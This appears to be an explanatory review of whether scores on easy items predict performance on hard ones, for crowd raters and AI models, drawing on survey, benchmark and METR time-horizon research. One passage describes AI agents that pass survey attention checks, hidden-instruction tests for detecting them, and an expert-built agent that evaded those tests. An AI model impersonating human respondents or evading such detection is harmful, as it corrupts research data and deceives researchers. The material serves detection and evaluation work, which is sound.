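On an easy item p is close to 1. Someone who is engaged 90% of the time gets about 95% of such items right, and someone engaged 40% of the time gets about 70%. On hard items with a p of 0.6, the same two people get 59% and 54%. The difference between them is 25 points on easy items and only 5 on hard ones, because an engaged rater almost never misses an easy item but gets many hard ones wrong. If two people are always engaged, but an expert has a p of 0.9 on hard items and a novice has 0.5, both still get nearly all the easy items right, so their scores on those items don't show which one is the expert.

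Survey researchers use attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer, to find careless respondents. A common kind tells people which option to select. People who fail these checks are also more likely to rush through a survey, according to *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*. A screen for knowledge, however, needs questions that some careful applicants will miss. It should also cover the different kinds of question in the job, as *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* recommends.

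Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of gold item in an experiment with 90 people who judged pairs of chatbot responses. Some gold items told people which response to choose, while others were realistic, meaning they looked like ordinary comparisons but had a clear answer. The researchers measured people's accuracy on the remaining comparisons. The difference between people who got every gold item right and people who missed at least one was larger when the gold items were realistic. One reason may be that careless raters can recognise an instruction and pay attention just long enough to follow it. Realistic items may also catch people who are trying but have poor judgement, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

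Raters might also adjust their effort to the pass mark. In Liu and colleagues' theory, a company pays a bonus to raters who do well enough on gold items. More gold items measure effort more precisely, but they also let a rater work just hard enough to earn the bonus. With n gold items, the variance in who gets the bonus therefore falls roughly as 1/√(n log n), far more slowly than if effort were fixed, in which case it would fall exponentially.

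Hata and colleagues found little sign that workers adjust their effort to the pass mark. They asked 1,134 people to check descriptions of photographs and required them to get either 70% or 96% of obvious gold items right, such as the phrase "A very tall sailboat" next to a picture of a woman in a white dress. Workers who could see that they needed only 70% still averaged about 94%. Of the 267 who could see that they needed 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below it. The strict pass mark thus improved the group because less accurate workers left, and it did not make those who stayed noticeably more careful.

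### Expert questions and a general screen

When a question needs specialist knowledge, even skilled people who try hard may do little better than chance. In 2023 David Rein and colleagues introduced GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote so that a web search would help little. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises how people did on them. Experts with or pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after adjusting for errors they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, despite having free use of the web and spending more than half an hour on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

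A general screen would have done little to close this 31-point gap. The non-experts were already highly skilled, and people who spend half an hour on a question are rarely careless, so nearly all of them would have passed an attention check or a reading test. Choosing the best of them wouldn't have helped much either. If their accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points and a reasoning test correlated at 0.4 with accuracy, keeping the top fifth of scorers would add just under 3 points. Even with a perfect test, keeping only the top hundredth would add 31 points only if the standard deviation were nearly 12 points.

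Easy questions about the subject itself would probably work much better. A few undergraduate questions on organic chemistry would separate most chemists from most other people, because those who can answer them have usually studied harder material as well. But even if the screen admitted only experts, the employer would still expect about a third of the answers to be wrong.

These comparisons use the full set of questions. GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that AI developers often use, would exaggerate the gap because it includes only questions that both expert annotators got right and most non-experts got wrong.

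### Raters who use AI

We can learn about raters from gold items only if the raters answer the items themselves. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) gave MTurk workers a summarisation task and estimated from their keystrokes and writing that 33% to 46% had used a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey in which 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers said they had seen responses written by AI.

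Screening can increase the share of workers who use a model. Suppose a third of applicants use one, and 90% of them get full marks on a gold test, compared with 20% of the other applicants. About 69% of the people with full marks will then be model users. If they keep using the model on the job, the employer is paying for the model's judgement. If they stop after passing, the employer knows nothing about how well they judge without it.

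Capable models can easily pass attention checks. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard checks. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that verifies identities and watches for odd behaviour across many surveys. They also distinguish AI agents that answer a whole survey from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. One of these critics works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

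Recent estimates of AI use in surveys vary widely, partly because they count different things. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) looked for any sign of AI help with written answers in surveys of 250 people in July and August 2025. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) tested 893 respondents on seven platforms for behaviour typical of AI agents. As a baseline, 211 people took the survey in person, and 2.4% of them failed at least one test. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a Prolific-funded study that searched about 5,200 responses for answers that a person probably hadn't written.

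| Study | What it counts | MTurk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Signs of AI help with a written answer | Over 80% | Under 10% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for AI agents | 41% | 6% to 20% (six platforms) |
| Prolific's study | Responses flagged as AI | About 16% | Under 1% (twelve companies) |

All three studies found far higher rates on MTurk than on the other platforms. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, but much of the older evidence on screening comes from it. Xu and Malkin could not confirm which answers came from a model. Westwood told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the lowest figures because Prolific hasn't released its detection tool, and that Prolific has a financial stake in the result. The studies cover paid surveys, and rates could be quite different among people who label data for AI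 developers.

A good record didn't keep AI users out either, since everyone in Xu and Malkin's study had an approval rate above 98% on their platform. On MTurk, blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but made the data worse. On Prolific, none of the 50 people asked not to use AI showed signs of using it, but so few did without the request that the difference may be due to chance. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and adding questions and instructions aimed at AI.

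Zhang and colleagues tried 12 tests and kept the five that AI agents often failed but people rarely did. They recorded how respondents typed, hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and asked questions designed to expose superhuman abilities. These tests caught every commercial agent working on its own. An expert with full knowledge of the tests built an agent that escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. The researchers therefore suggest that survey designers keep changing their tests.

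A person who asks a chatbot for advice is harder to catch, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may miss such raters. Many rating jobs require only a click on the better of two answers. A rater could show both answers to a chatbot on a phone and click on the one it picks, without leaving any unusual keystrokes.

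## Whether models that do better on easy items do better on hard ones

Screening works on people because those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. A developer who keeps the checkpoint or AI judge with the best score on easy questions relies on the same pattern among models. Researchers have looked for this pattern by collecting many language models' scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and applying the statistical methods that psychologists developed for human test-takers.

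### General factors across models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used factor analysis, which looks for a few unobserved quantities that could account for the correlations among many scores. They found three such factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). The statistical fit was poor by the usual standards, as they expected with only 29 language models. Two versions of InstructGPT had reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11, while no other model scored above 1.04. These two models account for about 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores, so the reasoning factor may largely reflect how OpenAI trained them.

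Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied many more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They started with 3,862 from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models, and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They found that a single general factor influenced all 12 tests, and a weaker one influenced only the tests of reading and knowledge. The data didn't fit the structure they had expected, which was four separate abilities like those that psychologists distinguish in people. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people.

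Part of that difference comes from the tests. Many had hundreds of questions, so luck affected the models' scores less than it affects people's. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a full intelligence test, because none of them involved spatial reasoning. But even the verbal parts of a standard intelligence test correlate with one another at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

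A correlation between two tests isn't necessarily a correlation between easy and hard questions, but Ilić and Gignac's data include a pair that comes close. The models averaged 74% on WinoGrande, where they choose the word that makes sense of an ambiguous sentence, and 18% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The correlation was 0.69. By the formula for expected gain, keeping the better half of the models on WinoGrande would raise the average on GSM8K from 18% to roughly 30%. The easy test would have been a useful screen, but the models it selected would still have failed most of the hard problems. (The scores date from March 2024, and leading models now find GSM8K easy.)

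Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted averages of the scores that capture the most variance. One such average captured nearly 80% of the variance across eight benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assumed that a single number could describe a model. They fitted the success curve from item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, with a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark.

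Most models had been tested on only a few of the 38 benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores out of a possible 6,802. On average, the curves explained 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The curves were fitted to these same scores, so they would probably predict new scores less accurately.

The largest of these studies, Kearns's (2026) master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 kinds of puzzle from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. The correlations ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

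| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 65.6% by one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Not given | Nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 | 38 | Not given | 71% to 81% by one number per model |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 | One factor has 72% of what five factors explain |

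The percentages come from different methods and aren't strictly comparable, but every study found that models good at one thing tend to be good at others. Models' rankings also seem to depend fairly little on the subject of the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

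The studies agree less about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors, while Ilić found one. It takes the conflict as a sign that the data don't yet meet the conditions for factor analysis. One condition is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities, and psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people.

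### Scale, training data and ancestry

Models differ in size far more than people's brains do. The smallest in Burnell and colleagues' sample had 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the largest had 530 billion. Since larger models tend to do better at most things, size alone could make scores on unrelated tests correlate. If size explains 30% of the variance in scores on each of two otherwise unrelated tests, the scores will have a correlation of 0.3.

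Kearns estimated from each model's size how well it should do on each kind of puzzle, subtracted that estimate from its actual score, and correlated the differences across kinds of puzzle. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about what we would expect if size explained 31% of the variance on each kind. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and their general factor, which implies that size explains a similar share of the variance in that factor.

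Parameter count is only a rough measure of scale because it leaves out how much text a model learned from. Ruan and colleagues used training compute, the total amount of calculation in training, which depends on both parameter count and the amount of text. Within a family of models that share a training recipe, compute accounted for more than 90% of the variance in their main component. Scale may therefore still explain part of the correlation that remained in Kearns's data.

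Training data may also explain part of it. Developers train on overlapping collections of text from the internet, and a better collection will probably improve a model in many subjects at once. A collection may also contain the questions and answers from several benchmarks, which would raise scores on all of them even if the model became no better at anything else.

Many published models are modified copies of a few others, which could also explain the correlation. As with the forty checkpoints from four families, it may come mainly from differences between a few families. Ilić and Gignac repeated their analysis on samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models, removing more near-copies each time, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that copies produced the general factor. But they identified copies in the smallest sample by comparing names and parameter counts, so related models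 with different names could have remained.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis, one factor dominated. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes model size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36% of the explained variance. But that analysis also converts the scores to a logistic scale, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom. With the conversion but without model size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 37%. The conversion therefore seems to have split the general factor, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the factor reflects model size.

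More basically, language models may not form a stable population. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and that the models in use change much faster than human abilities do. An employer can often assume that next year's applicants will resemble this year's, but a developer has less reason to assume this about models.

### Models of similar strength

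Scores on almost any two tests will correlate strongly in a sample that runs from old, small models to new, large ones. Epoch AI gives this as one reason for some of the high correlations in its data, because models released years apart perform differently on nearly every task. Developers usually choose from a narrower range, for example when picking a judge from this year's leading models.

Ho and colleagues estimate that 17 well-known models, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, span 1.25 units on their capability scale, but the ten strongest models at the time were within about 0.2 units of each other. If the spread of capability shrinks in proportion to this range, a correlation of 0.9 between capability and scores on a hard benchmark would fall to about 0.31 among the top ten, for the same reason that correlations fall within a single model family.

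Easy questions also separate strong models poorly. WinoGrande has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 on this scale, so the fitted curve implies scores of 93.4% for GPT-5 (capability 2.65) and 92.5% for o3 (capability 2.51). On the 1,267-question version that Ilić and Gignac used, luck alone could easily produce a gap of one percentage point in either direction.

When models are about equally strong overall, their particular strengths matter more. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Ho and colleagues' curves predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds one large component in benchmark scores and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on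 the second are good at acting as agents but bad at vision and perhaps at maths. Someone choosing a judge for software from the leading models would learn more from a short software test than from a general ranking.

### Predicting without knowing the cause

A developer can still use the correlations without knowing whether scale explains them, just as an employer can use one test score to predict another without knowing whether general ability or schooling links the two. If scale improves performance on both easy and hard questions, a good score on easy questions is evidence of scale, and therefore of a good score on hard ones.

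Ruan and colleagues tested such predictions on tasks where earlier researchers had seen performance jump suddenly once models became large enough, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For these two tasks, they fitted curves to 47 models trained with relatively little compute, then predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The curves used the main components of the models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, and they predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. They also published predictions for models that didn't exist yet, and these were accurate for later releases including Llama 3.1 405B. In a separate test, they used the scores of much weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

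These are predictions of a model's level, which is what a laboratory needs for validation. But Ruan and colleagues could fit their curves only because they already had the weaker models' scores on the hard tasks, which had known answers. A laboratory with labelled hard items could test its new model on them directly. Predicting the score instead saves money, or gives an estimate for a model that nobody has trained yet. If the laboratory can't check the hard items, it can't score any model on them, so it has no scores to fit a curve to.

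One option is to fit the curve on hard items that can be checked and assume that the uncheckable ones behave the same way. The risk depends on how much the relation varies between tasks. Kearns took each of the 19 kinds of puzzle in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of results on the chosen puzzle to predict the best 20%. In this test, Ruan and colleagues' method had an average squared error of 1.47 on the logistic scale, compared with 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. But its error was 0.09 for questions about a table of penguins and 10.09 for questions about sequences of events. Kearns's own method had a lower average error, though the difference could easily be due to chance, and it also did worst on sequences of events.

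The cause of a correlation between abilities matters when developers change how they make models. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). In a sample without such models, both abilities might have risen with size, and a good language modelling score would have indicated good reasoning. A developer who relied on that pattern would have underrated the reasoning of the first models trained to follow instructions. People's skills change too, but no employer can retrain every applicant at once in a way that breaks the link between two skills.

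### Accuracy on shifted data

Researchers who work on image classifiers have similarly asked whether models that are more accurate on fresh examples of the kind they were trained on ("in-distribution" accuracy) are also more accurate on a different kind ("out-of-distribution" accuracy). For example, a model might learn to recognise animals in photographs from some camera traps and then be used on photographs from others. The new photographs needn't be harder for people, but models often do worse on them, and the developer may have no labels for them.

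Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared ordinary accuracy with accuracy on shifted data for a wide range of models. If we plot each model as a point, with one accuracy on each axis, the points lie close to a line. This held for new versions of two standard image collections, for satellite photographs and for wildlife pictures, and across different network designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

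An upward-sloping line is enough for choosing between models. It can also help predict a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its ordinary accuracy. But as with Ruan and colleagues' curves, drawing the line requires labelled examples of the shifted data. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, the models' ranking also stayed stable while their scores fell, and measuring that drop required labels for the new photographs.

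Miller and colleagues also found weaker correlations in some cases, including certain artificial distortions of images and Camelyon17, in which models classify images of tissue. In their mathematical model, the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the variation in the data and the relations between its features.

The correlation can even be negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this in several datasets, and so showed that it isn't just a theoretical possibility. A simple example illustrates one way it can happen. Suppose a classifier can use an animal's shape, which gives the right answer 85% of the time everywhere, or the background, which gives the right answer 95% of the time in the original photographs but only 50% of the time in new places. A model that relies on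 the background for a share s of its answers, chosen at random, has these accuracies:

ordinary accuracy = 85% + 10s points

shifted accuracy = 85% − 35s points

In this case, a model loses 3.5 points on the shifted test for each point it gains on the ordinary one. A developer who picks the model with the highest ordinary score will pick the one that relies most on the background. Teney and colleagues warn that researchers who select models by ordinary accuracy, which is common and recommended practice, will in such cases necessarily miss the models that do best on shifted data. The researchers wouldn't notice, because they would never test the models they had discarded.

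If the correlation r between easy and hard scores is zero, screening wastes some of the developer's effort. If r is negative, testing more candidates and keeping only the top scorers on easy items makes the expected result on hard items worse. Miller and colleagues' evidence suggests that a positive r is common across quite different models and distribution shifts, but a developer can't tell from the easy scores whether r is positive for a particular set of models and a particular kind of hard item.

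### Training runs with the same ordinary score

We might expect the safest comparison to be between models that share a design, a starting point and training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 such models. Each began as the same copy of BERT, an early language model from Google, and was trained on the same sentence pairs, from a collection called MNLI, to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The models differed only in the random starting values of the final layer and the random grouping of the training examples.

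All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI test questions. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a diagnostic set that checks whether a model uses grammar. Some HANS items swap subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the two sentences contain the same words. Accuracy on these items ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

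A model that ignores word order and outputs "implies" whenever the words match will get every one of these items wrong. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes some of the 100 models as using roughly this strategy, while others used grammar with some success. It also cites Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models that used grammar and the models that matched words ended up in separate valleys of the loss landscape. This landscape is like a map where each place is a setting of a model's parameters and the height is the model's error on the training task. Training moves a model downhill, so the separate valleys suggest that the two groups learned different solutions rather than noisy versions of the same one.

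The ordinary test hardly distinguished these solutions because grammar and word matching almost always gave the same answer to its questions. If 1% of the ordinary questions resemble the subject-object items, two models that differ by 66 points on those items and are equally good at everything else will differ by about 0.66 points on the whole test, which is within the 1.2-point range of the 100 models. Adding more questions of the same mixture would measure this difference more precisely, but other small differences between models could still hide it.

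D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in use. Small random choices can decide which of these models the developer gets, because the data and the score don't. The earlier example used two invented models with different slopes to show that a score on easy items doesn't determine accuracy on hard ones. McCoy and colleagues' runs are a real case of this, even though every model came from one procedure.

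This is a particular concern for reward models, since developers make them by training an existing language model further, much as McCoy and colleagues did with BERT. Suppose a developer trains a reward model that gets 84% of ordinary comparisons right. Earlier runs of the same training method may be a poor guide to its accuracy on harder comparisons, unless those runs were about equally accurate on the harder comparisons too.

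We know less about whether larger models vary as much. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compared two sizes of BERT, training each 1,000 times to recognise sentences with the same meaning. The standard deviation of the error rate between runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger one. Some of this variation came from which questions the test happened to contain. Without it, the estimated standard deviations are 0.21 and 2.08 points. So larger models aren't always more consistent, at least when further training is unstable, as it was for the larger BERT. But these were ordinary test questions, so the result doesn't show how much the two sizes would differ on a diagnostic set like HANS.

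The same experiment shows how little a developer can gain by choosing among nearly equal runs. The smaller model's runs that scored in the top 15% on one set of questions beat the average of all its runs by only 0.09 points on a second set of the same kind. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07 between scores on the two sets, according to the formula for expected gain. The correlation was higher for the larger model because its runs differed more in quality.

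Both versions of BERT are tiny by current standards, so the range of 66 points shouldn't be taken as an estimate for a modern language model. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the variation arises because a network with few built-in biases has many equally good solutions available, and that reducing it may require stronger biases. Training on far more text might also reduce it, but that is a guess. If every run of a modern model handled swapped subjects and objects perfectly, scores on those items wouldn't vary, but they could still vary widely on items that are hard for the model.

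Repeating all of a frontier model's training a hundred times would be far too expensive, but repeating only the last stage, which turns a language model into a reward model, costs much less. A developer can then compare the resulting models on hard items without labels. When two of them disagree about which of two answers is better, one must be wrong, provided that one answer really is better. So if they disagree on 30% of such comparisons, their average error rate is at least 15%. Agreement is less informative, because both models may have learned the same mistake.

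## Whether questions easy for people are easy for models

When a laboratory validates a model on easy items, people have usually decided which items are easy. The laboratory is then assuming that the model makes most of its mistakes on questions people find hard. Comparing models with one another can't test this assumption, because they might all fail on the same questions that people find trivial.

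### Human time and model success

One way to measure how hard a task is for people is to time them. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, did this for 170 tasks, most of them in software, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a professional about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The researchers measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, but had to estimate it for 21 tasks.

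AI agents then attempted each task about eight times. They succeeded less often on longer tasks, and the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variance in their average success rate. Kwa and colleagues turned this into a success curve for each agent:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time the task takes people, β is the slope and h is the agent's "50% time horizon", the length of task on which it succeeds half the time. Difficulty here comes from people, while the test-takers are models, so the curve would be flat if human time told us nothing about model errors. *BRIDGE* uses the same relation in reverse: *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long a task would take people from how well models do on it.

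The relation is weaker or absent elsewhere. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for maths are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. A question can therefore be easy for people and hard for a model simply because it involves an image. OpenAI also found that the price of a freelance programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite two more cases in which human time predicted success poorly, one on understanding videos and the other on a broad range of tasks from the labour market. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes more generally that AI systems fail at some tasks that take people very little time and quickly do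 others that take people extremely long.

### The slope between two horizons

METR publishes an 80% time horizon as well as the 50% one, and together they give the slope. At 50% the log-odds of success are 0, and at 80% they are the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. The fall in log-odds each time the human time doubles is therefore

slope per doubling = 1.39 / log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's horizons for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. The ratio is 10.7, or 3.42 doublings, so the slope is about 0.41. METR (2026) later put the 50% horizon at 320 minutes, but it used an enlarged set of 228 tasks, so that figure shouldn't be combined with the 27 minutes. An older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes on the original tasks, which gives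 a steeper slope of about 0.70.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had made all its curves slightly too shallow, so it is useful to check the slope against newer figures. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a corrected 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its other figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The slope is again about 0.41. Later models may not allow a better estimate, because METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since adding Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

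The three pairs of horizons imply these success rates:

| Time the task takes people | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| 4 minutes | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 85% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 72% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 53% | 66% |

Opus 4.5 succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a professional five hours, but the curve still predicts that it fails about one in thirteen four-minute tasks. The curve reaches 99% success only for tasks that take a person less than seven seconds, though this figure only illustrates the formula. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

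The validation argument lacked a slope, and METR could calculate one only because it had tasks of up to 30 hours whose results a computer could score. METR's slope describes agents doing tasks, and a model that judges other people's solutions might have a different one.

### Failures on very short tasks

According to the table, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet does better than Opus 4.5 on tasks of up to about seven minutes, but this crossing of the two models' curves is probably not real. If it were, it could mislead anyone who selects models by their scores on easy items. METR tested several kinds of curve by leaving out a group of related tasks, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing group. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in slopes is noise. The horizons are also uncertain. The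 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20.

A few failures on very short tasks could also explain the shallow slope. A logistic curve with a normal slope predicts almost certain success on these tasks, which makes any failure extremely unlikely, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to make the failures more probable. METR demonstrated this by counting every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the results, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. These figures imply a slope of at least about 0.64 for the altered results.

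So two different kinds of model could produce a slope of 0.41. One gets gradually worse as tasks get longer. The other gets nearly everything right until tasks reach some length and then gets worse quickly, but it also occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial. For the second kind, a score on easy items mostly measures how often these occasional failures occur and gives little information about the length at which the model starts to get worse quickly.

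People fail on trivial tasks too. METR mentions research that puts their failure rate between one in 200 and one in 100, and one of its alternative curves caps models' success rate at 99.5% for the same reason. On Kwa and colleagues' shortest tasks, which take up to 30 seconds, skilled professionals succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or about 95%. The curve for Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of at least 97% on tasks of that length. Models may therefore differ from people in which easy tasks they fail, even if they don't fail more often.

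### Tasks of the same length

A success rate of 50% could mean that a model always succeeds on half the tasks, or that it succeeds half the time on every task. METR found something in between. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some property of the tasks other than their length must explain the difference.

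Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern among 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. Of the sets of repeated attempts, 83% ended in all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if a system's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people. This limits what a developer can gain from running an AI judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Repetition helps with items where the judge's verdict varies, but if the judge gets an item wrong every time, the majority will be wrong too.

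Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Kwa and colleagues report an average correlation of about 0.73 between models' success across tasks. The time a task takes people explains only part of this correlation, because tasks that take people equally long vary widely in how hard they are for models.

Nguyen and Fithian then estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems and compared it with the time it takes people. The two were closely related overall, but difficulty barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly more difficult for the AI systems than a 3-minute one. A curve that allowed for this flat stretch predicted results on new groups of tasks better than a straight line did. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which belong to the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the curved and straight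 versions were almost the same.

This also bears on a dispute over the 80% horizons. Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argues that METR overstates them about tenfold because it doesn't model how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. If Moss is right, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would be under three minutes and its slope only about 0.2. However, most of METR's alternative curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models. Nguyen and Fithian do model the variation, and their curves for the strongest systems are still close to the simple ones, so a tenfold error looks unlikely.

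### Which people find it easy

Kwa and colleagues also gave AI agents some real issues from METR's own software. One, which required short comments in ten Python files, was easy for the people who maintain the software but hard for the models. Maintainers took less than five minutes, while the models failed in all 30 attempts. However, a contractor who didn't know the software took more than an hour and a half. Across these issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, and the models' success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict.

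The contractors often struggled because they didn't know the tools, and some had to ask what a particular program or statistical method was. The models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase. A laboratory might therefore find that the time a task takes people predicts a model's success quite well, even though the model makes different mistakes than a person would.

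Some kinds of task are harder for models than their length suggests. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for "messiness", based on features such as limited resources and a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. They had particular trouble without clear feedback, for example when they had to guess a hidden mathematical function and each test of a guess was costly.

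This makes it risky to apply METR's slope to items that are hard in the strict sense, meaning that nobody can easily check their answers. A computer scores all of METR's tasks, and many give the agent feedback it can use to correct itself. An AI judge deciding which of two long arguments is better gets no such feedback, so its accuracy could fall faster as items get harder.

### No level of difficulty without errors

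There may be no level of difficulty for people below which models can be trusted. In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared several families of language models with human participants. The models did better on questions that people found easier. But scaling the models up and training them on human feedback didn't produce a range of easy questions where they made no errors, or where people supervising them could catch every error.

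The larger models had improved most noticeably on hard questions. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a data scientist at the Open University of Catalonia, pointed out in comments for Science Media Centre Spain that these models also tended to give plausible but wrong answers where they might have avoided the question. When a model avoids a question, the user can see that it has failed to answer. If an AI judge always gives a verdict, a developer can't tell its mistakes on easy items from its correct verdicts without checking them.

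José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told the Universitat Politècnica de València in *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that a main concern is the mismatch between models' performance and how difficult people think a task is. The group later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples, which the researchers describe as anecdotes, show that such failures still occurred in late 2024, but not how common they were.

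*Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (2024), by Yang and colleagues, pairs each easy question with a harder counterpart. Its consistency score is the probability that a model answers the easy question correctly, given that it answered the hard one correctly. GPT-4 scored highest, at 92.2%, so it failed about one in thirteen of the easy questions whose harder counterparts it had solved. Irrelevant details caused some of these failures, and misreading the question caused others. Stronger models were usually more consistent.

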